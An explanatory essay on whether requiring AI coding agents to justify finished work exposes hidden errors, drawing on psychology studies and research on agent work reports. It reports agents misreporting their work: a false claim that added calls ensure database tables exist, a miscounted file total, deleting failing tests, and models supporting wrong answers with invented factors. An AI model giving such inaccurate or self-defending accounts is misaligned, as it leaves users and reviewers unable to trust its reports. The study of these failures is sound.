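# Requiring AI agents to justify finished work as a check on hidden errors

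## What it means to make an agent justify finished work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Software developers now hand agents whole jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug, and often come back only when the agent has finished. One proposed safeguard is to make the agent finish by writing a short argument that its work is correct and does what the user asked. People disagree about whether this catches mistakes.

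*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program kept failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrongly told the user that this "ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them" (the indexers are parts of the program that need the tables). The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine only after the user objected, and found that it created nothing. The routine processed its SQL database commands in chunks and discarded every chunk because each one began with a comment, a note for human readers.

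### Agents, changes and rationales

Most agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. If the reply is a tool call, the program executes it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message instead. So every run that finishes normally ends with a written message to the user, whether or not the work is sound.

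The agent gives the user a change, meaning the finished edit to code or documents, and a work report, meaning its account of what it did, checked and achieved. The trajectory is the full record behind both, made up of the agent's messages, commands and tool results. We can examine the database case because its trajectory was kept in the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which comes from developers who opted in to public logging. The collection has grown to almost 18,000 sessions and includes the user's prompts, the agent's replies, file edits and shell commands, and the tool results.

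A rationale is a short argument, written after the work, that the change is correct and does what was asked. A work report doesn't always include one. For example, "I edited three files and ran the tests" contains no rationale. The agent's remark that its calls ensure the tables exist is a very short rationale, and it combines several claims that someone could check separately.

An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported that the number of pending to-do files had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing in its trajectory showed 10. They use a wider term, "unfaithful", which also covers claims that the trajectory doesn't support. More than a third of the work reports they sampled contained at least one unfaithful claim. They put the database case in a separate category,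 in which the agent cites a real intermediate step (adding the calls) as proof of a further effect (that the tables exist).

### Where a rationale comes in

Agents most often justify finished work in their final message. The standard Codex instructions, printed in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, require the agent to explain "where and why a change was made" and, for big changes, to add a walkthrough and a rationale.

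Another is the pull request, a proposed change to a code project that is submitted with a written description for others to review. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, shows the description in the same tab as the reviewers' comments and the results of automated tests in a separate tab, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Agents can now produce both the code and the description. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that takes a task, works in a temporary environment, edits a separate branch of the code, can run the tests, and opens one pull request. A reviewer who didn't watch the agent work depends on the description to learn what it meant to do and how much of the code the change affects. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) calls a mismatch between the description and the code "message-code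 inconsistency" and warns that agents could produce misleading descriptions at scale.

Some projects require a person, rather than the agent, to justify the work. Xarray's *AI Usage Policy* requires anyone who submits a pull request to be able to explain why each change is correct, and forbids pasting in AI-generated text as comments or review responses. Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* doesn't accept "The AI did it" as an answer to why a change was made. These rules are partly meant to help maintainers find out whether the submitter understands the code, which they couldn't learn from even a good rationale written by an agent.

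Finally, an agent may have to check its work before anyone else sees it. In GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent scans its new code for security holes, runs a code review on it, tries to fix any problems, and summarizes what it did before finishing the pull request. OpenAI's *Best practices* advises users to have Codex confirm that the final behavior matches the request and review its own edits for bugs. This is self-critique, a model's evaluation of its own output, with or without a revision. It is closely related to a rationale, but in self-critique the agent looks for faults, while in a rationale it makes a case for its work, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

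### "Why did I do this?" and "Why is this right?"

Someone who asks an agent to justify a change may want to know what led the agent to make it, or whether the change is any good. The first question asks for a causal report, a statement about the agent that is true if it names what actually produced the edit. A justification answers the second question by making an argument about the work, and whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on the agent's history.

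Philosophers have long made a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which a well-informed, impartial observer would see as favoring an act, from motivating reasons, which the person doing it sees as favoring it and acts on. Another version of the entry describes Galahad, who is doing something pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires, so his reasons explain his action without justifying it.

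The database case shows how explaining why an agent made an edit differs from justifying the edit. Suppose the user had asked the agent why it added the calls, and it had answered that it saw errors about missing tables and assumed the initialization step was absent. That might have been an entirely accurate report of what caused the edit, but the tables would still not have existed. Now suppose the routine had worked, but the agent had added the calls only because it was copying a pattern from another project. The claim that the calls create the tables in time would have correctly justified the edit, but it would have been false as an account of why the agent made it.

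The justification is also much easier to check than the causal report, because a reader can test it by opening the routine or restarting the server. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models. In that line of research, an explanation is "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the output and "plausible" if it convinces people, and it can easily be plausible without being faithful. (Yang and colleagues use "faithful" differently, to describe a report that the records of the work support.) *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model which produces a plausible rationale deserves credit for generating a rationale, but not for explaining its decision.

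Post-hoc rationalization is a worry for both justifications and causal reports. It is a plausible defence, made up after a decision, that neither tests the decision nor reports what caused it. But such a defence can be a sound argument if the change happens to be right, so the justification matters more than the causal report for checking finished work. The causal report can still show a reader where to look. For example, a reader would want to know if an agent deleted a failing test because it could not make the test pass.

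### Who notices the error

An agent could notice a mistake in its work while writing the rationale. We can call this the author route. Psychologists study a similar process in people called self-explanation, which means explaining material or one's own steps to oneself to help with learning. If the author route works, the agent can fix the change before handing it over, even if nobody ever reads the rationale.

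On the reader route, somebody else finds, by reading the rationale or testing its claims, that one of them is false. The reader can be a person, a different model, or the same model in a new conversation, without the history of the one in which it did the work. Whether this works depends on how clear the rationale is and how much effort the reader puts in, which is limited. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that they aimed more for efficient oversight than for perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

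In the database case, the author route failed, at least in the form it took there, because the agent wrote its sentence without noticing anything wrong. The reader route worked only in a loose sense, since the user found the problem by restarting the server rather than by reading the text. Once the user reported the errors, the agent went through its own routine and found the fault, so it apparently could have found the mistake earlier but had not looked.

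Two studies of coding agents cannot show how often writing a rationale leads an agent to fix something quietly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns between developer and agent. Of the 1,504 that were visibly resolved, 91.49% took explicit pushback from the developer, and the agent corrected itself in just 2.99%. Although that rate looks bad for asking an agent to justify its own work, it leaves out errors the agent caught while drafting its report, because the study counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to something. Yang and colleagues narrowed the same annotations further, to cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem.

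In Tang and colleagues' data, self-correction rose to about a fifth of resolved cases for malformed commands and similar slips, which they attribute to the immediate error messages such slips produce. This is suggestive because an agent writing a rationale gets no error message unless it runs something. There are also anecdotes on the other side. GitHub mentions a session in which its agent, reviewing its changes before submission, caught an overly complex piece of text-handling code and simplified it. But the problem was one of style, and the agent found it by running a review tool.

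### What to count

Any test of these ideas has to keep track of several outcomes:

- Errors found: faulty work that the agent or a reader identifies as faulty.
- Errors missed: faulty work that the agent or a reader judges to be right, also known as false acceptance.
- Correct work wrongly rejected: the opposite mistake, or false rejection.
- Correct work broken: a regression, in which a second pass breaks something that was correct.
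- Readers reassured wrongly: people who accept a faulty change because of the rationale, and who would otherwise have rejected it or looked further.

The share of errors an agent finds means little on its own, because an agent that flagged all its work would find every error. Suppose an agent has made 100 changes, 5 of them faulty. In a second pass, it flags 4 of the faulty changes and 11 of the sound ones. It fixes the 4, but breaks 4 of the 11 trying to improve them. It has found 80% of the errors and left 5 faulty changes, as many as before. If 20 of the 100 had been faulty, the same rates would have left about 7, a large improvement. So the better an agent is at the original task, the more false rejections and regressions matter.

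Yang and colleagues built an automated detector for unfaithful claims in work reports. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (its precision). In one false alarm, the detector rejected an agent's statement that installing some packages had generated a particular file, because the agent had not checked afterward that the file was there. The human annotators accepted the statement because the file had been absent before the installation, the installation had succeeded, and creating that file is a normal side effect.

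It also matters whether the error is in the agent's report or in its work. The agent that miscounted the to-do files had created and saved them properly, so only its report was wrong. An agent can also give an honest account of a job it failed to finish. An experiment that scores agents' reports therefore doesn't necessarily score the changes they made.

Wrong reassurance is the hardest of these to measure. Yang and colleagues describe "false assurance", in which someone accepts incomplete work without verifying it because the report made verification seem unnecessary. To show that the rationale was responsible, a researcher has to give the same faulty change to two comparable groups of readers, one with the rationale and one without, and compare how many in each group accept it.

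### Three views

On the most hopeful view, writing a rationale makes the agent notice its own mistakes, because explaining why a change is right forces it to re-examine steps it had taken for granted.

A second view is that the agent will defend whatever it has already done, so its justification will be a post-hoc rationalization that leaves errors in place and may make a reader more confident in them.

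Others hold that a rationale is useful only as a set of claims that someone else can check. On this view, its value depends on how well the claims can be checked and whether anyone checks them, not on what the agent noticed while writing it.

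## The case that explaining exposes mistakes

People often notice a flaw in a plan while explaining it to someone else. Programmers do this on purpose in "rubber duck debugging," where they explain their code line by line to a toy duck until they reach the line that doesn't do what they thought. Optimists about rationales think an agent can get the same benefit by writing one for its user.

According to this argument, an agent relies on many steps that it never puts into words while it works. To argue that the finished change is right, it has to write down at least the steps that conclusion depends on. It can then compare each one with what it knows about the code and the request. When it finds that a step is missing or false, it goes back and fixes the change.

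The agent in the database case wrote only that its calls ensure the tables exist. A full argument would have said that the calls run the routine, the routine splits the SQL into chunks, it executes every chunk, and the chunks create the tables. The routine did not execute every chunk, and an agent that had to write that it did would have had a reason to open the routine and check. So a defender of the view that explaining exposes mistakes can fairly reply that this case doesn't count against it, because the agent never gave the kind of explanation the view calls for. But the defender can't use this reply every time, because if every rationale that misses an error counts as too thin, no evidence could ever show the view to be wrong.

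### Students who explain to themselves

Most of the evidence comes from research on how students learn. The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues began this line of work with *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study of eight students. The students learned Newtonian mechanics from a textbook and then studied three worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. Worked examples tend to leave out the reasons for each step. One of the three treats the knot where three strings meet as "the body" without explaining why the knot matters rather than the block hanging from it. After each line, the students said aloud what they understood, if they had anything to say, and they later solved 19 problems.

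The researchers then compared the four students who did best on the problems, who averaged 82% correct, with the other four, who averaged 46%. The stronger students had given 15.3 explanations per example and the weaker ones 2.8. Before seeing the examples, the two groups had stated Newton's laws equally well.

Most relevant here, the stronger students said they didn't understand something 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the weaker students. At the line about the knot, three of the four stronger students said they were lost, and none of the weaker ones did. This fits the idea that people who explain things to themselves see problems that others miss. However, eight students is a tiny sample, and the stronger ones may simply have been better at physics and more talkative about it. The order of events also fits poorly with the hopeful view, which needs explaining to produce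 the noticing. When the stronger students noticed that they were confused, they went on to give an explanation 85% of the time, so in those cases the noticing came first and prompted the explaining.

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether explaining causes better understanding by telling some students to explain. The study gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen of them had to explain what each sentence meant. The experimenter also asked them what particular parts of the system were for, and pressed them when they were vague. The other ten read the passage twice. From a test before the reading to one after it, the explainers improved by 32 percentage points and the rereaders by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5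 points. Eight of the 14 explainers ended up with a fully correct picture of how blood circulates, compared with two of the nine rereaders who hadn't started with one.

The explainers also spent longer on the passage, an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes against 1 hour and 6 minutes, which may account for some of their advantage.

Chi and her co-workers think that explaining works partly by making people fill gaps. The passage gave the purpose of only 11 of the circulatory system's 22 parts. One student read that the septum divides the heart in two, with one side pumping to the lungs and the other to the body, and worked out that it must be there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". Explaining also makes people face conflicts between the text and what they already believe. Another student had thought that blood goes from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it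 returns to the heart first, he put the new route into his own words and corrected his understanding.

This resembles finding a bug, but the students in the experiment kept reading a correct text as they explained it, and an agent with a finished change may lack that help. About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong. These did no measurable harm, and Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation might even be useful, because it states a belief that a later sentence in the text can contradict. Once an agent has finished its work, nothing will contradict its explanation unless it opens a file or runs something.

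They also expected small, partial explanations to work better than complete ones. They describe a student who had read about blood clots and could explain how a cut heals by means of platelets and a scab. Asked for his own theory, the same student said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Each account made sense by itself, and giving the first did not lead him to abandon the second. A rationale for a finished change is also a complete account. If Chi and her co-workers are right, an agent would do better to explain each edit as it makes it.

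### How large the benefit is

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and four co-authors published a meta-analysis of experiments on self-explanation, which Bisra (2020) describes in detail in *Inducing self-explanation*. It covers 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants. Each comparison was between a group that researchers had directed or prompted to explain and a group left unprompted. The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65.

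Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of how much people's scores vary:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the prompted and unprompted groups, s is the standard deviation of the scores within the groups, and J is a correction, slightly below 1, for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.55 means the prompted group scored about 5.5 points higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted ones. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), which summarizes the meta-analysis for teachers, calls this a medium effect.

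The benefit depends on what the comparison group did. The effect was 0.67 in the 41 studies where that group got nothing beyond the basic task, 0.35 in the six where it received a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 in the seven where it used another study technique. So perhaps half of the headline effect comes from doing anything extra with the material. In the five studies that reported equal study time for both groups, the effect was 0.41.

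Bisra also sorts the studies by what the prompt asked people to do:

| What the prompt asked for | Mean g | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Define or elaborate a concept ("conceptualize") | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as a paragraph ("explain") | 0.68 | 12 |
| Give reasons for one's own choice or decision ("justify") | 0.42 | 20 |
| Give reasons for someone else's choice or decision | 0.43 | 8 |
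| Explain one's own planning or performance ("metacognitive") | 0.19 | 3 |
| Predict the next step and explain why | 1.37 | 1 |
| A mixture of these | 0.70 | 8 |
| Something else | 0.32 | 4 |

A rationale is most like the "justify" prompts, and asking an agent to go back over how it did the job is most like the "metacognitive" ones. Both kinds of prompt had smaller effects than average, and the metacognitive effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the evidence for differences between categories is limited. Leaving aside the lone prediction study, the only statistically significant difference was between conceptualizing and metacognitive prompts, and there were just three metacognitive studies. Studies in different rows also differed in other ways, such as the subject and the type of test. Still, the 0.55 that an advocate of rationales might quote comes partly from tasks that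 look little like justifying a decision.

The findings on timing are more encouraging for the advocate. In eight studies, people were asked for explanations only after they had gone through the material. The average effect was 0.57, about the same as the 0.52 for prompts given along the way. So explaining late doesn't seem to ruin the benefit, at least when people are explaining a lesson.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) covered only mathematics and found smaller gains. On tests given the same day, the effect was 0.28 for carrying out procedures, 0.33 for understanding concepts and 0.46 for adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem. On tests given between a week and a month later, the effects for procedures and concepts fell to 0.13 and −0.05, neither reliably different from zero, while the effect for adapting procedures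 fell only to 0.32. Each of these later figures was based on seven experiments at most.

Gains that fade are a serious problem for a teacher but matter much less for an agent, which only needs to notice its mistake once, before it hands over the change. The relevant figures are therefore the same-day ones, which are modest.

### Finding out that you can't explain something

Other experiments measured how explaining affects people's confidence in their understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

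They found a similar drop for natural phenomena, such as how tides occur, but not for procedures, such as how to bake cookies, or for the plots of films. So writing an explanation makes people less confident when they thought they knew how something works and find they know only roughly what it does, rather than making them more modest about everything. The agent that assumed the initialization routine would create the tables was in this position.

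This is the best support for the claim that putting steps into words exposes a missing step, but it gives less support to the idea that it exposes a false one. Someone who tries to describe how a lock works and runs out of things to say has discovered a missing step, but someone who wrongly believes that the key pushes a single bar aside can write a complete explanation without getting stuck. Bisra makes the related point that students with a fragmented picture often know it has holes, while students with a wrong but coherent picture can produce explanations that make sense to them. More than half of the students in the 1994 circulation experiment had wrong pictures of that kind.

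A lower rating also doesn't show that someone has found a specific error. Rozenblit and Keil's participants learned that they understood a device less well than they had thought, but not necessarily which of their beliefs about it were wrong. The experiment also gave them nothing to repair.

### Explaining your own answer

The experiments described so far had people explain a textbook, a worked solution or how a zipper works. None had people look for errors in their own work after they considered it finished. A student can score higher on a later test without having caught any mistakes in earlier answers. Studies of programmers who annotate their own changes come closer to the agent's situation, as do a few mathematics experiments in which learners explained their own answers.

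Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found three studies that compared explaining correct information with explaining one's own reasoning before getting feedback. Explaining correct information worked better in all three. In one of them, which Robert Siegler published in 1995, five-year-olds worked on a series of problems. After trying each problem, some had to explain the correct solution, some had to explain their own solution before hearing whether it was right, and some didn't have to explain anything. The children who explained correct solutions improved substantially more than those who explained their own. Children who explained their own solutions did no better than those who explained nothing. Their solutions were often wrong, so they spent much of their time justifying errors.

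The five-year-olds in these three studies had to explain their own answers before anyone told them whether they were right, as an agent does when it writes a rationale. No other design in this literature is as close a match, although three studies of young children are limited evidence about software agents. Learners do benefit from explaining why a wrong answer is wrong, sometimes more than from explaining correct answers alone, but only when someone has told them it's wrong, and an agent with a hidden error hasn't been told.

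Explaining can also do harm. *The hazards of explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments in which people learned to sort things into categories. When the most obvious pattern had exceptions, people who had to explain why items belonged to their categories learned less well than people who didn't. Explaining made them look for a broad rule, which they then applied to cases it didn't fit.

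This hazard matters for code because many bugs are exceptions to a rule that mostly holds. Initialization routines generally create tables, but the one in the database case didn't. An agent that asks itself why its change should work may well give the general rule, accept it, and be less likely to look for the exception.

Prompts also direct attention. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe experiments on mathematics and on tax law in which prompts about concepts improved people's grasp of the concepts but made them worse at the procedures. In the tax law experiment, people who received the prompts did fewer calculations while they studied. An agent with limited time and text could similarly use them on its argument when it might have run another test.

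### What would have to carry over to a language model

There is reason to expect a rationale to help a language model even if the model doesn't learn like a student, because writing gives it more computation. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A model that answers at once can do only a limited number of operations before its answer begins. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it another round of computation with every token, and it can use the earlier steps as input to the later ones. A rationale 300 tokens long gives the agent 300 more rounds in which it might detect a problem.

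*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's LaMDA model solved more grade-school word problems when it wrote out its working before the answer, but not when it wrote the working afterwards. On one set of problems, it got 6.5% right when it answered directly, 14.3% with the working first, and 6.1% with the answer first. When it wrote a row of dots in place of the working, it got 6.4%, so the improvement depended on writing relevant steps, not just extra tokens.

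LaMDA was very weak by current standards, but the last result doesn't depend on a model's strength, because text that comes after an answer can't improve the answer unless the model can go back and change it. An agent usually can, since the files are still there to edit. But a run ends with the agent's message to the user. If the agent first writes its rationale in that message, it can no longer fix any mistakes it notices and can only report them. For the author route to work, the agent has to write the rationale while it can still use its tools.

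How much a rationale adds also depends on what the model has already written. Many agents now reason at length before and between their actions. If an agent's reasoning already includes the sentence "the routine creates the tables", repeating it in a rationale makes no new step explicit and adds little to the computation already done. Similarly, children who had first been taught what the equal sign means gained nothing further from prompts to explain their solutions. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lesson had already supplied the inferences the children would otherwise have made themselves.

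A rationale can still be useful when a model reasons a lot. An agent can write thousands of words on how to make a change and very few on whether the change worked. Asking for a rationale prompts the agent to consider this once there is a finished edit to examine. The benefit should be largest where the earlier reasoning was short or only about what to do next.

The experience of getting stuck may be the hardest part to reproduce in a language model. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings because they tried to produce the next step and couldn't. A language model can nearly always produce a plausible next sentence. Where a person would stall in explaining how the routine handles its chunks, a model may write "it executes them in order" and continue. For the author route to work, the model would have to distinguish a step it has seen in the code from one that merely sounds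 right, and then check the code. Researchers have begun to have models explain their own code to test whether this happens.

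## The case that justification defends mistakes

People often get stuck explaining how a lock works, but rarely when asked why they did something. Psychologists have found that people answer fluently even when they don't know why, and will give reasons for choices they never made. The second view of rationales applies this finding to agents. If an agent can produce a convincing reason for whatever it has done, neither the agent nor anyone else can learn from that reason whether the work is right.

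### Reasons without access to causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passersby said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

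In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

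Nisbett and Wilson think such reasons come from a general theory of what usually makes people act, rather than from looking inward. Their best evidence is that outsiders give the same answers. They had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but left out a description of a baby's messy crib for some of them. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. If someone who never had an experience gives the same account of it as someone who did, the account probably doesn't draw on the experience.

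On this theory, people report causes correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible. An agent that worked the same way could accurately say that it added some calls because it saw errors about missing tables. It would be less likely to report that it had copied an irrelevant pattern from a nearby file.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Other psychologists objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies, and a reanalysis of one found that people did have some access to their own mental processes. The studies therefore don't establish that people never know why they act. But the case against rationales needs only the weaker claim that people can give fluent reasons that are wrong, and there is good evidence for that.

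The stocking example also shows how a reader could catch a bad justification without knowing what caused it. The other three pairs had any merit a shopper saw in the chosen pair, as anyone could have found by comparing them.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to justify choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

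Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they said afterward they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to mention it.

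Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for faces people had chosen. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one cited the dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. An agent would make this second kind of mistake if it described the edit it meant to make rather than the one in the file. A reader could catch that by looking at the file.

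If people can defend a face they turned down seconds earlier as easily as the one they picked, then the fact that they can defend it tells us nothing about which they preferred. The same goes for rationales, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it:

odds that the change is right, given a convincing rationale = odds beforehand × P(convincing rationale | change right) / P(convincing rationale | change faulty)

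Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 changes are right, and it writes a convincing rationale for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the faulty ones. That makes 76 right changes and 18 faulty ones with convincing rationales. If a reader accepts only those 94, about 81% of what they accept will be right, barely better than the 80% they would get by accepting everything. If the agent could convincingly defend only 30% of its faulty changes, about 93% of the accepted changes would be right. On the pessimistic view, agents are much closer to the first case.

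Choice blindness, as Johansson and colleagues call the effect, is weaker evidence about work that has a right answer. Participants could not tell from the photographs that they were defending the wrong face, because they had only their memory of a brief preference to check against. An agent asked to defend its database change can open the routine and see that it discards every command. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that the agent will think it needs to look.

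### Before and after the decision

In the experiments on stockings and photographs, people had little at stake. Research on accountability examines how people behave when they expect to have to justify themselves to others.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these, some knew the other person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before recording a position, and others afterward.

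Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and whether the person connects them. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The averages were as follows:

| Audience the participant expected | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
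|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to answer to a stranger with unknown views thought more broadly if they hadn't yet taken a position, and more narrowly if they had. Tetlock and colleagues call the broader thinking preemptive self-criticism, because people try to anticipate objections, and the narrower thinking defensive bolstering. Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also had to answer for it. Those with no audience scored about the same whether or not they had taken one.

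In the 1989 experiment, the participants who wrote their thoughts afterward had known about the conversation before they took a position, but they still became defensive once they had committed themselves. An agent may also defend its mistakes, even if its standing instructions require a rationale for every change and it always expects to account for its work. *Accountable for What?* (2021) sets defensive bolstering aside for civil servants, reasoning that they should expect to answer for their work at any time and so will think self-critically from the start. Advance warning may have made the participants' positions better considered, but the experiment couldn't detect this because it recorded these participants' thoughts only afterward. A standing demand for a rationale could therefore improve an agent's change while the rationale remained a one-sided defence.

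The experiment is limited as evidence about errors because it measured integrative complexity, not accuracy, and a person can see many sides of an issue and still get it wrong. The drop in scores was also small, about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. And the effect came from more than giving reasons. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, list four things that make people feel accountable: someone is watching, others can trace the act to them, they expect to explain it, and they expect consequences. Several of these applied to the accountable participants, who signed their names and expected a recorded conversation. The participants with no audience also wrote down their thoughts, and that alone didn't make them defensive.

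Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly special conditions. A demand for a rationale after finished work meets some of them:

- *People learn that they will have to answer before they form an opinion.* A request that arrives after the agent has finished fails this condition. A standing instruction meets it, with the doubt just described.
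- *They don't know the audience's views.* The agent doesn't know which detail the user will ask about, but it does know that the user would like to hear that the job is done.
- *The audience is well informed and wants accuracy.* A developer who can read the code qualifies. A user who delegated the job because they couldn't do it themselves may not.
- *The audience cares about how people reached the decision more than about the result.* "Argue that this change is right" asks about the result. "List what you checked and what you didn't" comes closer to meeting the condition.
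- *The audience has a legitimate reason to ask.* A user who commissioned the work plainly does, though it's unclear what difference this makes to a model.

Justifying finished work most clearly fails to meet the timing condition, which also has the most support. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) likewise describes accountability as reducing bias only if people feel accountable before they start the task. Even then, the benefit isn't dependable. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025), holding people accountable for either their process or the outcome had no significant effect on their moral judgments.

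Philip Tetlock's account of bolstering gives defenders of rationales one good reply. In an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, he described bolstering as what people do when they must answer for something they can't undo. The participants in the 1989 experiment couldn't take back the positions they had recorded, but an agent that still has its tools can easily rewrite its change. If people become defensive because they can't undo what they did, a rationale that the agent writes before handing over its work should be less defensive than one it writes afterward. I know of no experiment with people that settles this for finished work with a hidden error.

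### The argument about language models

People defend their decisions partly to save face, and an agent may have no face to save. So the pessimist needs a separate argument for models, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent writes its rationale, its finished work and the steps that led there are already in its context, the text from which it produces its next words.
2. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before, and the continuation that best fits a record of confident work is an account of why the work succeeded.
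3. This account is not a readout of the computation that produced the work. The model composes it afresh, using the text in front of it and what it learned in training about how people justify such things.
4. So the agent will tend to defend its work whether or not the work is right.

Some direct evidence supports the claim that models fit their justifications to what they have already said. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no first and explained afterward. When they wrongly said that a number wasn't prime, they gave false factors for it. Shown the false claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had therefore supported their earlier answers with claims that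 they could often identify as false.

Those models committed to an answer before writing out any reasoning. Current models usually reason first, and their training rewards correct answers, so they often stop partway and reverse themselves. A model can also coherently continue a record of work by writing "That's wrong, because the routine skips every chunk," so coherence doesn't force it to defend a mistake. Researchers have to measure how lenient models are toward their own output.

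### What models leave out of their explanations

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a simple case of a model misdescribing its own computation. The researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

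The model's explanation closely resembles the students' reports about the messy crib. The model gave the account any outsider would have given, since schools teach addition by carrying the 1. But the example is weak evidence that models defend their *mistakes*, because the model's answer was correct. Its explanation misdescribed how it had reached the answer but still justified it, since carrying the 1 does show that 36 and 59 make 95. A user could have relied on the explanation to check the sum.

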